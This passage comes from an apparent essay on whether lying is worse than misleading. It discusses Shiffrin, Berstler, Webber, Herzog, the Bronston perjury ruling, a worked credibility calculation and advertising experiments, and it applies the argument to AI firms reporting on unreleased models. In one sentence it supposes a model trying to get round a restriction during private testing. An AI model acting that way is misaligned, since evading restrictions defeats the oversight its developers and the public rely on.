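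Barber agrees that precision and authority matter, but denies that lies threaten them more than evasions do. A liar relies on the exact meaning of her words, so evasive talk, if anything, does more to blur meaning. Barber therefore proposes a broader category, dishonesty, which covers expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by saying it or insinuating it. On this view, the spokesperson who answered a question about nights with a fact about laboratory tests abused the practice of communication just as a liar would have. Someone who scatters a neighbour's rubbish over the neighbour's lawn to make him believe there are foxes about has deceived him without abusing that practice, because he hasn't told the neighbour anything.

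Shiffrin could still defend a special rule against lying. Her argument requires that people, and adversaries in particular, have at least one channel they can rationally trust. If everyone knew that speakers misled but never lied, listeners could no longer trust what speakers implied, but they could still trust what speakers asserted, and enemies could still negotiate by spelling everything out. This is a reason to protect assertion first, but not to excuse misleading.

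### Why Shiffrin treats deception separately

Shiffrin finds it harder to say when deception is wrong than when lying is. Judging a lie only requires comparing what the speaker presents as true with what she believes, but judging a deception also requires considering what she left unsaid and what she could have foreseen her audience would conclude. Shiffrin thinks people are entitled to keep many of their thoughts to themselves, because nobody can think freely without some control over what they reveal. So letting someone go on believing something false isn't always wrong.

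The listener may also share the responsibility. Shiffrin starts from the value of accurate beliefs and then asks who, in a given setting, is responsible for making sure that a particular person has them. Sometimes a listener forms a false belief by misinterpreting what she heard, and whether the speaker should have prevented this depends on the context.

She illustrates a similar division of fault with a case of silencing, which she thinks is more like deception than like lying. Brian mentions Alice's race for a relevant reason, and a bigoted audience takes her remarks less seriously as a result. The fault may belong to the audience alone. But if Brian knew or ought to have known how they would react, he may share it, and it could matter whether he had another way to make his point. By that standard the heater company has little excuse, since its spokesperson needed only to add that the tests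 lasted two hours.

Shiffrin defines deception broadly, to include false beliefs that a speaker causes unintentionally. When a speaker misleads deliberately, the listener's share of the responsibility does little to excuse her, just as a mugging victim's carelessness does little to excuse the mugger in Saul's example. Berstler adds a case in which the wrongdoer counts on the victim's mistake. Pam knows that Gertrude is contrary, so she covers a dangerous building site with warning signs to tempt her to walk in, and Gertrude breaks her leg. A speaker who plans on her listener's inference is in Pam's position.

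### Berstler's fairness account

Berstler agrees with Shiffrin that a lie can be wrong without damaging anything, but she explains the wrong as a kind of cheating. She begins with a theory of meaning from the philosopher David Lewis. Nothing about the sound of the word "safe" connects it with safety. On Lewis's theory, simplified, two conventions among speakers make the connection for whole sentences:

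- Truthfulness: speakers assert a sentence only if they believe what it means.
- Trust: when speakers assert a sentence, their listeners come to believe what it means, unless they have some other reason not to.

These regularities survive many exceptions. They also sustain themselves, because as long as most people follow them, everyone who wants to communicate has a reason to follow them too. If English speakers reliably said "It's safe" when they believed something was dangerous, listeners would soon catch on, and the sentence would come to mean "It's dangerous."

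Berstler then applies a principle of fair play, which she adapts from the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and John Rawls. When people restrain themselves by keeping to rules that benefit everybody, anyone who has enjoyed the benefit has a duty to keep to the rules too, even if breaking them would make no difference. In Berstler's example, the members of a university department take turns bringing snacks to a weekly tea. One of them comes every week and eats the snacks but never brings any. The tea carries on as before, but she has still wronged her colleagues.

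The principle needs limits, since receiving a present doesn't oblige anyone to give one back. Berstler sets four conditions, and argues that Truthfulness meets them all:

1. The practice must be cooperative. People give presents on their own, but a convention exists only because many people keep to it together.
2. It must be worth its costs. Someone whose club embezzles most of her dues doesn't owe them as a matter of fairness, whereas speakers get a language in return for giving up lies and reckless assertions.
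3. It must be reasonably just. If the students had to bring snacks that only the professors could eat, fairness wouldn't oblige them to. Some groups do get less benefit from language than others, because people wrongly give their word less weight, but Berstler thinks the benefits to everyone are large enough for the duty to stand.
4. It must be voluntary. Berstler replies that people can opt out of language by refusing to speak and to believe what anyone tells them.

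Her reply on the last condition is the least convincing, because hardly anyone could live that way. But as she notes, some political philosophers think fair play can also create duties about goods such as clean air, which nobody can easily refuse.

A liar benefits from Truthfulness while breaking it, so she cheats everyone who speaks the language. She cheats the person she lies to only as one of those speakers. Berstler supports this with the biblical story of Abraham, who fears that King Abimelech will kill him if the king learns that Sarah is Abraham's wife, and so says, truthfully, that she is his sister. The king has plausibly lost any right to a truthful answer, yet it still seems better for Abraham to mislead him than to lie. Berstler argues that this is because Abraham still owed something to other speakers.

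A misleader takes no such advantage. The spokesperson who says that no heater caught fire in the tests asserts only what she believes, and so keeps to Truthfulness. Berstler argues that there is no matching convention for implicatures for her to break. A convention of meaning ties words to a particular content through regular use, and no such convention ties Judith's remark about the best dessert she'd had all week to praise for Quentin's cake. Listeners have to work out such messages case by case.

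Berstler recognizes that some implicatures have become conventions. If Josh ate three cupcakes, "Josh ate two cupcakes" is strictly true, but listeners regularly take a number to mean exactly that number. She suggests that someone who exploits this convention does the same wrong as a liar. So if five heaters had overheated and the company announced that two had, she could say that it had cheated as a liar does, though its announcement was literally true.

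Even if all this is right, misleading may be unfair in another way. Conversation depends on people giving helpful answers when it would be easier not to, and everyone benefits when they do. The journalist takes the spokesperson's reply to be helpful because most replies are. The spokesperson therefore benefits from other people's helpfulness without being helpful in return. Berstler could agree and still rank lying as worse, since a liar exploits the same helpfulness and also breaks Truthfulness, but she would then have to count misleaders as cheats too, though lesser ones.

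In *Lying, Misleading and Fairness*, Viebahn objects to the account on other grounds. If someone who thinks a nuclear reactor is sound calls it a tinderbox, Viebahn would count that as a lie. Yet the speaker breaks no convention, because the sentence doesn't conventionally mean that the reactor is likely to fail. Berstler can answer that a metaphor isn't an assertion and so can't be a lie, which brings the dispute back to what counts as a lie.

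Viebahn's objection about who suffers the wrong is harder to answer. He suggests that most people feel a lie wrongs the person who hears it in a way that a misleading statement would not, whereas on Berstler's account the extra wrong falls equally on strangers who never heard the lie. Berstler can say that the hearer has a further complaint because the liar deceived her, but the victim of a misleading statement has that complaint too. Viebahn also doubts that people generally prefer misleading to lying. In one of his cases, a keen but untalented cook wants compliments even when they're insincere. His wife could lie and call his oversalted soup delicious, or she could say that her mother used to make that soup on Christmas Eve and she loved it. The evasive answer seems worse, since it might make him suspicious. Viebahn thinks the debate needs proper studies of what people believe about such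 cases, and these would also help settle whether Berstler is explaining a real pattern of judgement.

### One liar in a large community

Berstler also applies her doubts about damage to Webber's argument. She grants that on a desert island with three people, one person's lost credibility might matter to the whole community. But in a community of millions, she thinks people lose little when one liar is no longer credible. They might have learned what it feels like to be the liar, which isn't much use to them. She allows two exceptions, where the deceiver has highly specialised scientific knowledge or is the only witness to a significant event, but thinks both are too unusual to support Webber's general argument.

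Webber has a partial answer. He defends a shared attitude toward lying, so the relevant loss is the one that would follow if everyone took lying more lightly. That loss may be large even if no single liar has much effect. But this answer relies on a claim about the combined effect of many lies, and Berstler's observation that assertion survives constant lying applies to that claim too.

Berstler's exceptions may also be more common than she suggests. A community often depends on a few people who have seen something that others can't check, such as the inspector who examined a bridge or the only laboratory that has tested a new drug. A company that keeps its test results private can fall under both exceptions at once, and an AI firm describing an unreleased system may be in the same position. Berstler's objection is strongest when the public can easily find the same information elsewhere,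 but when it can't, her exceptions restore much of the strength of Webber's argument.

### Williams and Herzog on protecting assertion

Bernard Williams doubted that assertion deserves special protection. In the section "Fetishizing Assertion" of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he discusses St Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop. Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors met him, failed to recognise him, and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. Later Christians admired him for escaping without a lie. As Huete Rodríguez reports, Williams thought Athanasius had no good reason to treat a false assertion as morally different from a more indirect deception, since both betray trust. Williams's own example is a person who tells you that someone has been opening your mail. You naturally conclude that it wasn't her, and if it was, you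 would take no comfort in her sentence being true.

The charge of fetishism fits people who care whether their sentences are true but not at all what their listeners end up believing. It fits Webber, Shiffrin and Berstler less well, since each of them explains what people gain from reliable assertions. But Williams's example shows the limits of those explanations. The person whose mail it was trusted the speaker, and preserving the community's practice of assertion does not make her any better off.

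In 2020 the philosopher Lisa Herzog offered a different reason for protecting assertion, based on the social rules that communities happen to have. As Huete Rodríguez reconstructs her argument, people take their cue from those around them, as experiments suggest in which one group member's cheating led others to cheat more. Social rules against wrongdoing therefore help people to act well, and everyone has some responsibility not to start what Herzog calls a cultural slope, in which breaches gradually wear a rule away. She holds that the rule against lying is clearer than the rule against misleading. To know that someone has misled you, you often need to know what she intended, and you may wonder whether you were careless yourself and hesitate to confront her. A lie therefore endangers a rule that people can easily recognise and enforce, while a misleading statement may or may not shift a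 rule that was already blurred. On this view, someone who is going to deceive should mislead rather than lie.

Huete Rodríguez makes two objections. The first is that most lies stay hidden, so the community usually does not notice when someone breaks the rule against lying, just as it usually does not notice when someone misleads. For example, a man who cheats on his girlfriend and invents an old university friend to explain his text messages may never give her reason to doubt him. The second is that being public does not make a wrong worse, just as a murder is no worse because the murderer openly asked for directions to his victim.

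This narrows Herzog's claim without making it false. She is concerned with the example a deceiver sets, and a deception can set an example only if others notice it. Setting that example would make a noticed lie worse, but it doesn't have to explain why a hidden lie is wrong.

The other objection is deeper. Huete Rodríguez doubts that ordinary people keep separate rules against lying and misleading. Parents who tell a child not to lie are usually asking for honesty in general, and someone whose brother has eaten her cookies will be as angry at a misleading denial as at a false one. The thesis cites a study in which people counted some deceptive implicatures as lies. But participants in Hall and Mazzarella's experiments often preferred an informant who had hinted at a falsehood to one who had stated it, which suggests that they drew some distinction. If most people have a single rule against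 dishonesty, a person who openly misleads erodes it too, and Herzog's argument gives little reason to prefer misleading to lying.

Even if lying and misleading break separate rules, the rule against misleading may be more fragile because it is less clear. People notice a breach of a clear rule and can object to it, but they may let a series of small evasions pass until nobody expects a full answer. Herzog's own concern about gradual erosion could therefore count against misleading, depending on how people respond to it.

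No survey of public trust could overturn Shiffrin's or Berstler's case against lying. Shiffrin's account of deception depends on what an audience could foreseeably conclude, but not on how much trust it then loses. Berstler thinks misleading can be wrong because it deceives, but its effect on trust could not make it a breach of Truthfulness. For Webber and Herzog, and for anyone who thinks deception makes everyone's assertions less credible, how much misleading harms people beyond its immediate victims is an empirical question. Their arguments depend on whether people who discover that they've been misled still believe the speaker's assertions, whether they begin to doubt others who did nothing wrong, and whether people who see someone mislead start doing it themselves.

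## Does the argument still hold for a firm that misleads as a habit?

American perjury law already treats a speaker who keeps to the literal truth much as Webber says a community should. It makes lying under oath a crime, but usually not misleading with true answers. The judges who settled this gave reasons that depend on someone being in the room to ask another question.

### Samuel Bronston's Swiss bank account

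Samuel Bronston owned a company that produced films in Europe. In 1962 it had 37 bank accounts in five countries. The company sought protection from its creditors in 1964, and two years later Bronston answered questions under oath about its assets. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. "No, sir," Bronston said, which was true. The lawyer asked, "Have you ever?" and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

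That was true as well. But Bronston had also had a personal Swiss account for more than five years, according to *Tilting at Windmills* (Frey, 2003), a memoir by the government lawyer who later argued the case. The creditor's lawyer took the reply to mean that Bronston had never had a personal account, and moved on.

A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction. In January 1973, in *Bronston v. United States*, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion relied on the wording of the statute, under which a witness commits perjury by stating something he doesn't believe to be true, and Bronston believed what he had stated. Burger accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably conclude that Bronston had never had a personal account, but Congress had not made it a crime to imply something false. In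 a footnote, he reconstructed the listener's reasoning much as Grice would in print two years later. Competent witnesses don't usually give irrelevant answers, so the lawyer may have supposed that Bronston mentioned the company's account because he had never had one of his own.

Burger saw no reason to extend the perjury statute. He concluded that the remedy is the "questioner's acuity", because an alert lawyer could have solved the problem with "a single additional question". A lawyer who hears an answer that misses the question has reason to ask again. Honest witnesses also give such answers when they are nervous or have misunderstood the question, and if juries could convict people for seeming to want to mislead, witnesses might be afraid to testify.

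Webber proposes the same remedy for a misleader's hints, and the extra question is harder to dodge in a courtroom. Bronston's lawyer, Sheldon Elsen, told the justices that the referee in charge of the hearing could have directed Bronston to answer, according to the transcript of the Supreme Court oral argument in *Samuel Bronston v. United States* (1972).

Yet nobody asked the question, even though the creditor's lawyer was a professional who had Bronston under oath and the referee beside him. Frey recalls the justices repeatedly asking him why the lawyer hadn't followed up. He could only repeat that the jury had found that Bronston meant to deceive his creditors, and that Bronston had succeeded. The truth came out because Bronston had given his creditors a general waiver of bank secrecy, and one of them obtained the records and took them to the government.

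Elsen offered an innocent explanation for Bronston's answer. "You" can mean a company, as when somebody asks Mr Ford how many cars he made in June, so Bronston may have thought the lawyer was asking about the company's accounts. Bronston's personal account had been dormant for about four years, and Elsen said it held no money for the creditors. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the question was about personal accounts, but acknowledged that this was open to doubt.

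### Who chooses the facts

Green (2001) explains in *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* that perjury requires a literally false assertion, whereas deceptive words or conduct are enough for mail fraud, securities fraud or obtaining property by false pretences. People tend to view misleading as less wrongful than lying, other things being equal, and Green argues that such moral distinctions help to shape the criminal law.

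The moral distinction can't explain the whole pattern, though. If misleading deserved leniency as the lesser wrong, a swindler who used only true statements would deserve it as much as a witness does. Burger gave a better explanation in another footnote, borrowing from the drafters of a model criminal code. A person committing fraud generally chooses and arranges his own statements, while lawyers and the presiding officer largely decide what a witness has to disclose.

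A company also chooses what to talk about in its public statements, which facts to include, how to arrange them and when to publish. Readers don't get the warning that Burger relied on, an answer that doesn't address the question, because nobody has asked one. If the heater company prints "In all our laboratory tests, not one heater has caught fire" in an advertisement, the reader has no question of her own to compare it with.

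López (2023), in *The Whole Truth?*, finds a similar limit in the Bronston opinion. The trial judge had imagined a person who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, answered five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because it responds to the question and gives the questioner no sign that anything is missing. López infers that the ruling, though famous for tolerating misleading testimony, may protect literally true answers only when a listener can see that they don't answer the question.

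They were also protecting the weaker party. López reports that the legal scholars Lawrence Solan and Peter Tiersma largely defend the ruling, partly because a questioner has so much more power than a witness and could trap an honest person with an ambiguous question. A company addressing the public usually has the advantage, because it knows the facts and can spend a week drafting a sentence with a team of lawyers.

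Defending Bronston before the Supreme Court, Elsen conceded that he would have been troubled if his client had answered that way as a candidate for high office. He said he would want "the absolute maximum forthcoming type of candor" from anyone seeking a position of high public trust. A firm that asks people to rely on its own account of a danger resembles that candidate more than it resembles Bronston, a debtor who was answering questions only because his creditors had summoned him.

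Courts also deal with speakers who deceive people through carelessness, and Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, argues that philosophers should study this too instead of concentrating on deliberate manipulation. She holds that negligent deception may be wrong even when deliberate deception about the same information would be permissible, and that much depends on the relationship between the people involved. If the heater company deliberately misleads a rival about the launch date of its next model, many people would regard that as fair competition. But a shopkeeper who has cleared his shelves for the new stock has good reason to complain if the company carelessly leaves him with the same wrong date.

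Carelessness can damage listeners' trust as much as misleading them does, though it isn't misleading as defined here. Suppose customers have drawn a false conclusion from the company's announcements five times in a row, and each time the press office believed its wording was clear. The customers have as much reason to stop relying on what the company implies as they would if it had meant to mislead them. Whether the company was careless or deliberate affects how much blame it deserves, and perhaps whether it will improve after someone complains.

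Courts leave much ordinary deception unpunished. One possible reason Alexander and Sherwin (2003) give in *Deception in Morality and Law* is that disapproval and damage to reputation may control it better than judges could. Webber's argument also relies on reputation. Reputation can control deception only if people find out about it, and misleaders can suffer less damage to their reputations than liars only if people can tell them apart.

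### Can the public ask another question?

Hardly anyone who reads a company's statement can question the company about it, but one person can ask on behalf of the rest. Jeremy Paxman questioned Michael Howard for everyone watching, and a reporter who asks the heater company whether it has run a heater for eight hours can find out for all of its customers. This partly answers Rees's objection about victims who suspect nothing, since somebody more suspicious can ask for them. But the answer then has to reach the people who read the original statement.

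Asking once is not enough because, as Rogers and colleagues point out, people can palter even when the target asks. The journalist asked the heater company's spokesperson the right question and was still misled. She needed to notice that the reply was about tests, wonder how long they had lasted, and ask again. Bronston's questioner also knew exactly what he wanted to find out, but he missed it.

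For the simple question to work, the company also has to be willing to reply. Howard was in a studio, where everybody could see that he refused to say yes or no. A company can publish a statement and take no questions, or send the same paragraph to every reporter who writes in. It can also say that it never comments on unreleased products. If it says so every time, whether the truth is flattering or not, a reporter learns nothing from its refusal.

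A policy of not commenting on unreleased products can be perfectly honest, but it becomes misleading when a company volunteers good news about such a product and cites the policy only when asked about the rest. A patient reporter can catch this by keeping a list of what the company has been willing to discuss. Once the list shows that the company comments on successes and stays silent about failures, the reporter can again treat a refusal to comment as a sign of bad news.

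Webber's catch-all question about other relevant facts is also weaker when the speaker represents a company. An individual's truthful answer covers everything she knows, but a press officer who has never met the engineers can truthfully say that she knows of nothing else, and her answer covers very little of what people at the company know. So a reporter needs to ask what the engineers found, or ask to speak to one of them. The company can again refuse, but it then has to refuse on a specific point.

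### When the firm is the only witness

Bronston's creditors could also consult his bank's records, which he had given them permission to see. An outsider who wants to know how an unreleased AI model behaves may have no equivalent. The company can test the model privately for as long as it likes before release. During that time, the public knows only what the company reports, unless the company lets outsiders test the model or an employee speaks out.

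In one respect this strengthens Webber's case, since the firm falls under Berstler's exception for sole witnesses. If people can believe the firm's assertions but not its hints, they still know something about the model and can learn more by asking precise questions. If they can't believe its assertions either, they know nothing about the model, because there is nobody else to ask. The difference between a liar and a misleader is therefore greatest when the firm is the only witness.

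It is hard to know whether a firm that misleads never lies. As in Howard's case, it may avoid lying only because it fears exposure. If so, its assertions will be reliable where outsiders can check them and less reliable where they can't, as with claims about a model that nobody else has used. A firm that avoided lying on principle would be just as truthful about the unreleased model as about everything else. But outsiders would see the same long record of checkable statements that turned out to be true from either firm. That record is good evidence about the next checkable statement, but weaker evidence about one that nobody can check.

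Once a company releases a model, customers can test some of what the company said about it beforehand, and a company that expects this has a reason to be careful. But customers who use a revised version can't confirm a claim that the model never tried to get round a restriction during private testing. Nor can they check anything about a model the company decides not to release.

### Words with private definitions

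Webber's argument also requires listeners to tell whether a deceptive statement was false or only misleading. That can be hard when a company uses an ordinary word in its own sense, as the following three statements by an invented AI firm illustrate.

- "We have paused training." Within the firm, "pause" means starting no new large training runs. Engineers continue the runs that are already under way.
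- "We have not deployed the model." The firm uses "deploy" only for selling access to outside customers. Its own staff use the model all day to write the company's software.
- "The model is safe." The firm calls a model safe when it has passed a list of tests that the firm wrote.

Each statement is true by the firm's definition, but readers who take the words in their ordinary sense are likely to believe something false. Whether the firm has lied depends on which definition determines what it asserted. The first statement is a lie if the ordinary meaning applies and the firm knows that training hasn't stopped, but it is only misleading if the definition in the firm's glossary applies.

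American appeals courts have dealt with this problem in different ways. Terrance Eddy sent the US Navy a forged medical diploma and a forged college transcript. When asked under oath whether he had submitted an "official college transcript", he said no. López considers this a lie, but reports that the appeals court followed *Bronston* and held the answer literally true as Eddy understood "official", since a forgery isn't an official document.

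Another defendant, DeZarn, was asked under oath whether a party in 1991 had been a political fundraising event, and he answered, "Absolutely not." The 1991 party had raised no money, but the questioner had the year wrong and meant a party in 1990, where DeZarn had collected campaign contributions. The same appeals court upheld his perjury conviction in 1998 because the jury could find that he knew which party the questioner meant.

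The judges' reasoning about DeZarn fits public statements better than the reasoning about Eddy. They judged DeZarn by what he knew the question to mean, and a firm can likewise be judged by what it knows readers will take its words to mean. A firm that knows readers will understand "paused" as "stopped" can't excuse itself with an internal glossary. The reasoning about Eddy would let any company escape a charge of lying by using its own definition of a word, provided that it sincerely held that definition.

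Engineers need precise terms, and a firm that explains beside its announcement what it means by "deployed" has given readers what they need. But a defined term can mislead people who hear it without the definition. In his deposition in the Paula Jones lawsuit, President Clinton denied having had sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky, and López notes that he was answering according to a definition that Jones's side had supplied. Frey sees a resemblance to Bronston, since on at least one interpretation the misleading denial was literally true. The lawyers in the room had the definition in front of them, but most people who later heard about the denial did not, and to them it sounded false.

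Suppose a newspaper reveals that the invented AI firm continued some training after announcing a pause. To decide whether the firm had lied, a reader would have to find its definition of "pause", check that the firm had been using that definition before the announcement, and judge whether the announcement made it clear. Few people would do this, and those who did might still disagree. López cites experiments, published by Izabela Skoczeń in 2021, in which lay participants didn't always agree on how to interpret misleading statements. Even those who agreed that a statement was misleading disagreed about whether to class it with lies. López uses these results to oppose the legal scholar Ira Robbins's proposal to extend perjury to misleading testimony, because juries would have to make the same judgement. Newspaper readers have less time and evidence than a jury.

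### An invented example with numbers

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether readers can make this judgement. The numbers are invented and come from no survey.

Suppose a reader knows of three kinds of firm. Candid firms neither lie nor mislead, misleaders mislead but never lie, and liars do both. Before learning anything about a particular firm, she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it is candid, 0.2 that it is a misleader and 0.1 that it is a liar. Credibility in implicature is the chance that the firm is candid, which is 0.7. Credibility in assertion is the chance that it isn't a liar, which is 0.9, because candid firms and misleaders both assert only what they believe.

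Over the next year, the press may expose one of the firm's statements as misleading or as a lie. The chance that it exposes a misleading statement is 0.02 for a candid firm, 0.5 for a misleader and 0.1 for a liar. The chance that it exposes a lie is 0.005 for a candid firm or a misleader and 0.5 for a liar. The 0.02 and 0.005 figures allow for honest mistakes, such as a wrong number that everybody takes for a lie.

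To update her opinion, the reader multiplies the chance she first gave to each kind of firm by the chance that such a firm would produce what she has just seen, then divides each result by the sum of the results. A reader who can't tell which kind of deception the press has exposed adds the two chances for each kind of firm, which gives 0.025, 0.505 and 0.6.

| What the reader registers | Candid | Misleader | Liar | Total |
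|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exposed misleading statement | 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.124 |
| An exposed lie | 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035 | 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.0545 |
| Some deception | 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.0175 | 0.2 × 0.505 = 0.101 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.060 | 0.1785 |

Dividing by the totals gives the firm's credibility afterwards.

| What the reader registers | Credibility in implicature | Credibility in assertion |
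|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| An exposed misleading statement | 0.014 ÷ 0.124 = 0.11 | 0.114 ÷ 0.124 = 0.92 |
| An exposed lie | 0.0035 ÷ 0.0545 = 0.06 | 0.0045 ÷ 0.0545 = 0.08 |
| Some deception | 0.0175 ÷ 0.1785 = 0.10 | 0.1185 ÷ 0.1785 = 0.66 |

Webber is right about readers who can tell lies from misleading statements. For them, an exposed lie ruins the firm's credibility in both assertion and implicature. An exposed misleading statement ruins its credibility in implicature but slightly raises its credibility in assertion, as he thinks the Paxman interview may have done for Howard.

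A reader who registers only "some deception" ends up giving the firm 0.66 for credibility in assertion, whichever kind of deception the press exposed. If the firm misleads but never lies, she begins to doubt assertions she could have relied on and gives it no credit for not lying. If it lies, she still trusts its assertions far more than she should. Her confusion harms her in both cases, which supports Webber's view that people ought to keep the distinction between lying and misleading. But private definitions can make it impossible for her to do so, however careful she is.

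If a firm misleads habitually, the two readers' views of it move further apart with each exposure. Suppose the press exposes four misleading statements by the same firm, one a year, and each exposure is independent of the others. The reader who can tell lies from misleading statements ends up almost certain, at 0.999, that the firm doesn't lie. The other reader's confidence that it doesn't lie falls to 0.59 after the second exposure and 0.50 after the fourth. Her confidence keeps falling after the first year because the example assumes that liars get caught deceiving slightly more often overall than misleaders do, 0.6 against 0.505. If those figures were reversed, her confidence would fall in the first year and then slowly recover.

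Webber's result also depends on the assumption that liars rarely get caught misleading. The example sets this chance at 0.1, on the reasoning that a firm prepared to lie has less need to mislead. But a dishonest firm might mislead whenever it can and lie only when it must. If liars got caught misleading as often as misleaders do, at 0.5, an exposed misleading statement would lower credibility in assertion from 0.90 to 0.70, even for a reader who can tell lying from misleading. Credibility stays intact only if the chance for liars is below about 0.13. So critics who doubt that a misleader keeps her credibility in assertion are in effect disputing this number, which nobody has measured for companies.

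In the example, the sole witness is a firm that the press rarely catches. Under the original numbers, a year without any exposure raises credibility in implicature from 0.70 to 0.83. If outsiders can check so little that every chance of exposure is ten times smaller, such a year raises it only to 0.71. The reader would still learn as much from an exposure, because the ratios between the chances are unchanged, but she would have to wait about ten times as long for one.

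### Who can rely on a firm that never lies

If a firm never lies, reporters can learn a lot by questioning it. A reporter who suspects that "deployed" has a special meaning can drop the word and ask, "Has anyone inside the company used the model for work this week?" The firm can answer truthfully or refuse. If it answers, she can combine the answer with its other statements, and each new true statement rules out more of what it might be hiding. If the firm lied, she would learn little more from twenty answers than from one. People who say that misleading is just as bad as lying tend to overlook this advantage.

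Regulators who can demand answers are even better placed, because they can stop a firm from refusing to answer. They are closest to the position of the lawyer who questioned Bronston. Specialists benefit even without asking questions. An engineer who reads "In all our laboratory tests" will wonder about heaters outside the laboratory, and she can read the sentence as claiming only what it states.

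These people are useful to everyone else only if they pass on what they learn in words that ordinary readers understand. A reporter who finds out that staff use the undeployed model every day protects the public by reporting that fact. If she writes only that the firm "misled" people, readers learn to be suspicious, but not which of the firm's statements they can still believe.

Readers who can't question the firm, don't know its definitions and never see the reporter's article can't use its truthfulness. Webber can reply that a liar would leave them no better off and would give the reporter nothing to work with. This is true, so his ranking still holds for a firm that misleads as a habit, as long as it doesn't lie. But the ranking doesn't help these readers decide what to believe about a danger. They rely mostly on what the firm implies, so some of them will leave the heater on overnight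 before a reporter gets a truthful answer about the two-hour tests.

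## Do people who have been misled start to distrust everyone?

Webber counts only the damage a deceiver does to her own credibility. If people who catch one company misleading them also stop believing its honest competitors, the misleading company harms those competitors too. Consumer researchers have found this carry-over distrust, mostly in tests with advertisements. It is much less clear whether misleading people is enough to cause it or whether it takes a lie.

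### From one advertiser to the next

Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie published the best-known experiments in *The Defensive Consumer* (2007). According to Ray, in *Suspicious minds*, a news story from Darke's university, they found that deceptive advertising made people respond more negatively to later advertisements, both from the same source and from others. The effect still appeared when people saw the later advertisements 24 hours after the deception.

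Darke's explanation is that deceptive advertisements "induce negative beliefs about advertising and marketing in general". Suppose a customer who read the heater company's advertisement learns that the tests lasted only two hours. She could conclude that this company presents facts selectively, or that companies in general do. If she draws the broader conclusion, she will apply it to the next advertisement she sees, even one for another company's kettle.

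Darke and Ritchie's result is good evidence that deception in general makes people doubt other advertisers, but it doesn't establish that true but misleading statements do. If the deceptive advertisements in the experiments were literally true, a false implicature was enough to cause this distrust. If they asserted something false, the experiments show only that lies cause it. Ray's news story says that deceptive advertisements make people cynical about all advertising, "not just the ones making false claims", which suggests that the original claims were false. That phrase is weak evidence, though, because research on advertising often uses a single word for both false and misleading claims. *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, by Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, calls an advertisement misleading if people who have seen it hold more false beliefs than a comparison group. That test is useful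 to a regulator, but a lie, a true statement with a false implicature and a clumsy sentence could all count as misleading under it.

A later paper gives a better reason to expect that they would. Earlier researchers had found that when a product fails, people think worse of it and of closely related products. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that disappointed expectations also produce distrust, which can lower people's opinion of unrelated products and companies. Bad surprises had a stronger general effect than good ones, so a company that exceeds expectations can't be counted on to restore the trust another company has destroyed.

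If disappointed expectations trigger the distrust, a false implicature should trigger it too. A customer who wakes up to a smoking heater has had her expectations disappointed whether the company said it was safe at night or only implied it. By the same reasoning, a careless company could cause carry-over distrust without meaning to deceive anyone. These are inferences from the proposed mechanism, and Darke and colleagues did not compare lies with misleading statements.

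They also found that distrust had a somewhat stronger effect when people could examine the second product for themselves. For example, a customer who doubts an honest kettle maker's advertisement may examine the kettle for signs of a trick rather than notice that it is well made.

### Rushed disclaimers

The closest experimental parallel to lawyerly truthfulness is research on the disclaimers that announcers read very quickly at the end of radio advertisements. Every word of a disclaimer can be true, but the speed suggests that the company doesn't want listeners to take it in. *On the Dangers of Pulling a Fast One* (Herbst, Finkel and colleagues, 2012) tested how listeners react.

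In their first experiment, 73 students read about Apollo, an invented maker of wireless devices. Some read that a consumer magazine had given Apollo 91 out of 100 for trustworthiness, some read that it had scored 31, and the rest read nothing about its trustworthiness. Everyone then heard an advertisement for an Apollo headset. It ended with a warning that the headset emits radiation and that studies "have not conclusively shown that this radiation is harmless". The announcer read this warning in about four seconds to some students and about seven to others. All the students then rated how likely they were to buy the headset on a scale from 1 to 7.

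The second experiment, with 158 students, used an energy drink. Some heard that it came from Gatorade, a brand that students trusted, and others that it came from Omega, an invented brand. In a follow-up, 78 students heard an advertisement for the fast-food chain Taco Bell, then rated Taco Bell and two of its competitors, Chipotle and Qdoba. A separate group had rated Taco Bell as moderately to not very trustworthy.

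| Brand rated | Willingness to buy after a normal-paced disclaimer | After a fast disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, with a low trust score or none | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Apollo, with a high trust score | 3.00 | 3.77 |
| Omega | 2.34 | 1.35 |
| Gatorade | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Taco Bell | 3.20 | 2.49 |
| Chipotle and Qdoba, after the Taco Bell advertisement | 5.37 | 5.28 |

For Omega, and for Apollo when students had no reason to trust it, the fast disclaimer lowered willingness to buy by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The small increases for the trusted brands could easily be due to chance. Students who had read nothing about Apollo's honesty reacted to the fast disclaimer much like those who had read that it was untrustworthy. Looking evasive can therefore make people less willing to buy from an unfamiliar company, even if nobody has ever caught it deceiving anyone.

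Herbst and colleagues also varied what the energy drink's disclaimer said. Half the students heard a health warning, and the other half heard the good news that the ingredients can improve physical performance and alertness. A fast disclaimer reduced willingness to buy Omega about as much with the good news (from 2.47 to 1.42) as with the warning (from 2.15 to 1.28). If suspicion had made the students listen more carefully, the good news should have done Omega no harm. They seem to have reacted to the speed alone.

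The Taco Bell follow-up is the only one of these tests that measured carry-over to competitors, and it found none. The fast disclaimer lowered willingness to buy from Taco Bell, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and it barely changed the ratings of Chipotle and Qdoba. Herbst and colleagues call these data preliminary. The effect on Taco Bell was less than half a standard deviation, and an experiment with 78 people would usually miss an effect half that size on its competitors. The students also liked the competitors much better than Taco Bell, and the other experiments suggest that a fast disclaimer doesn't hurt a brand people already trust, so an unknown taco chain might have suffered more.

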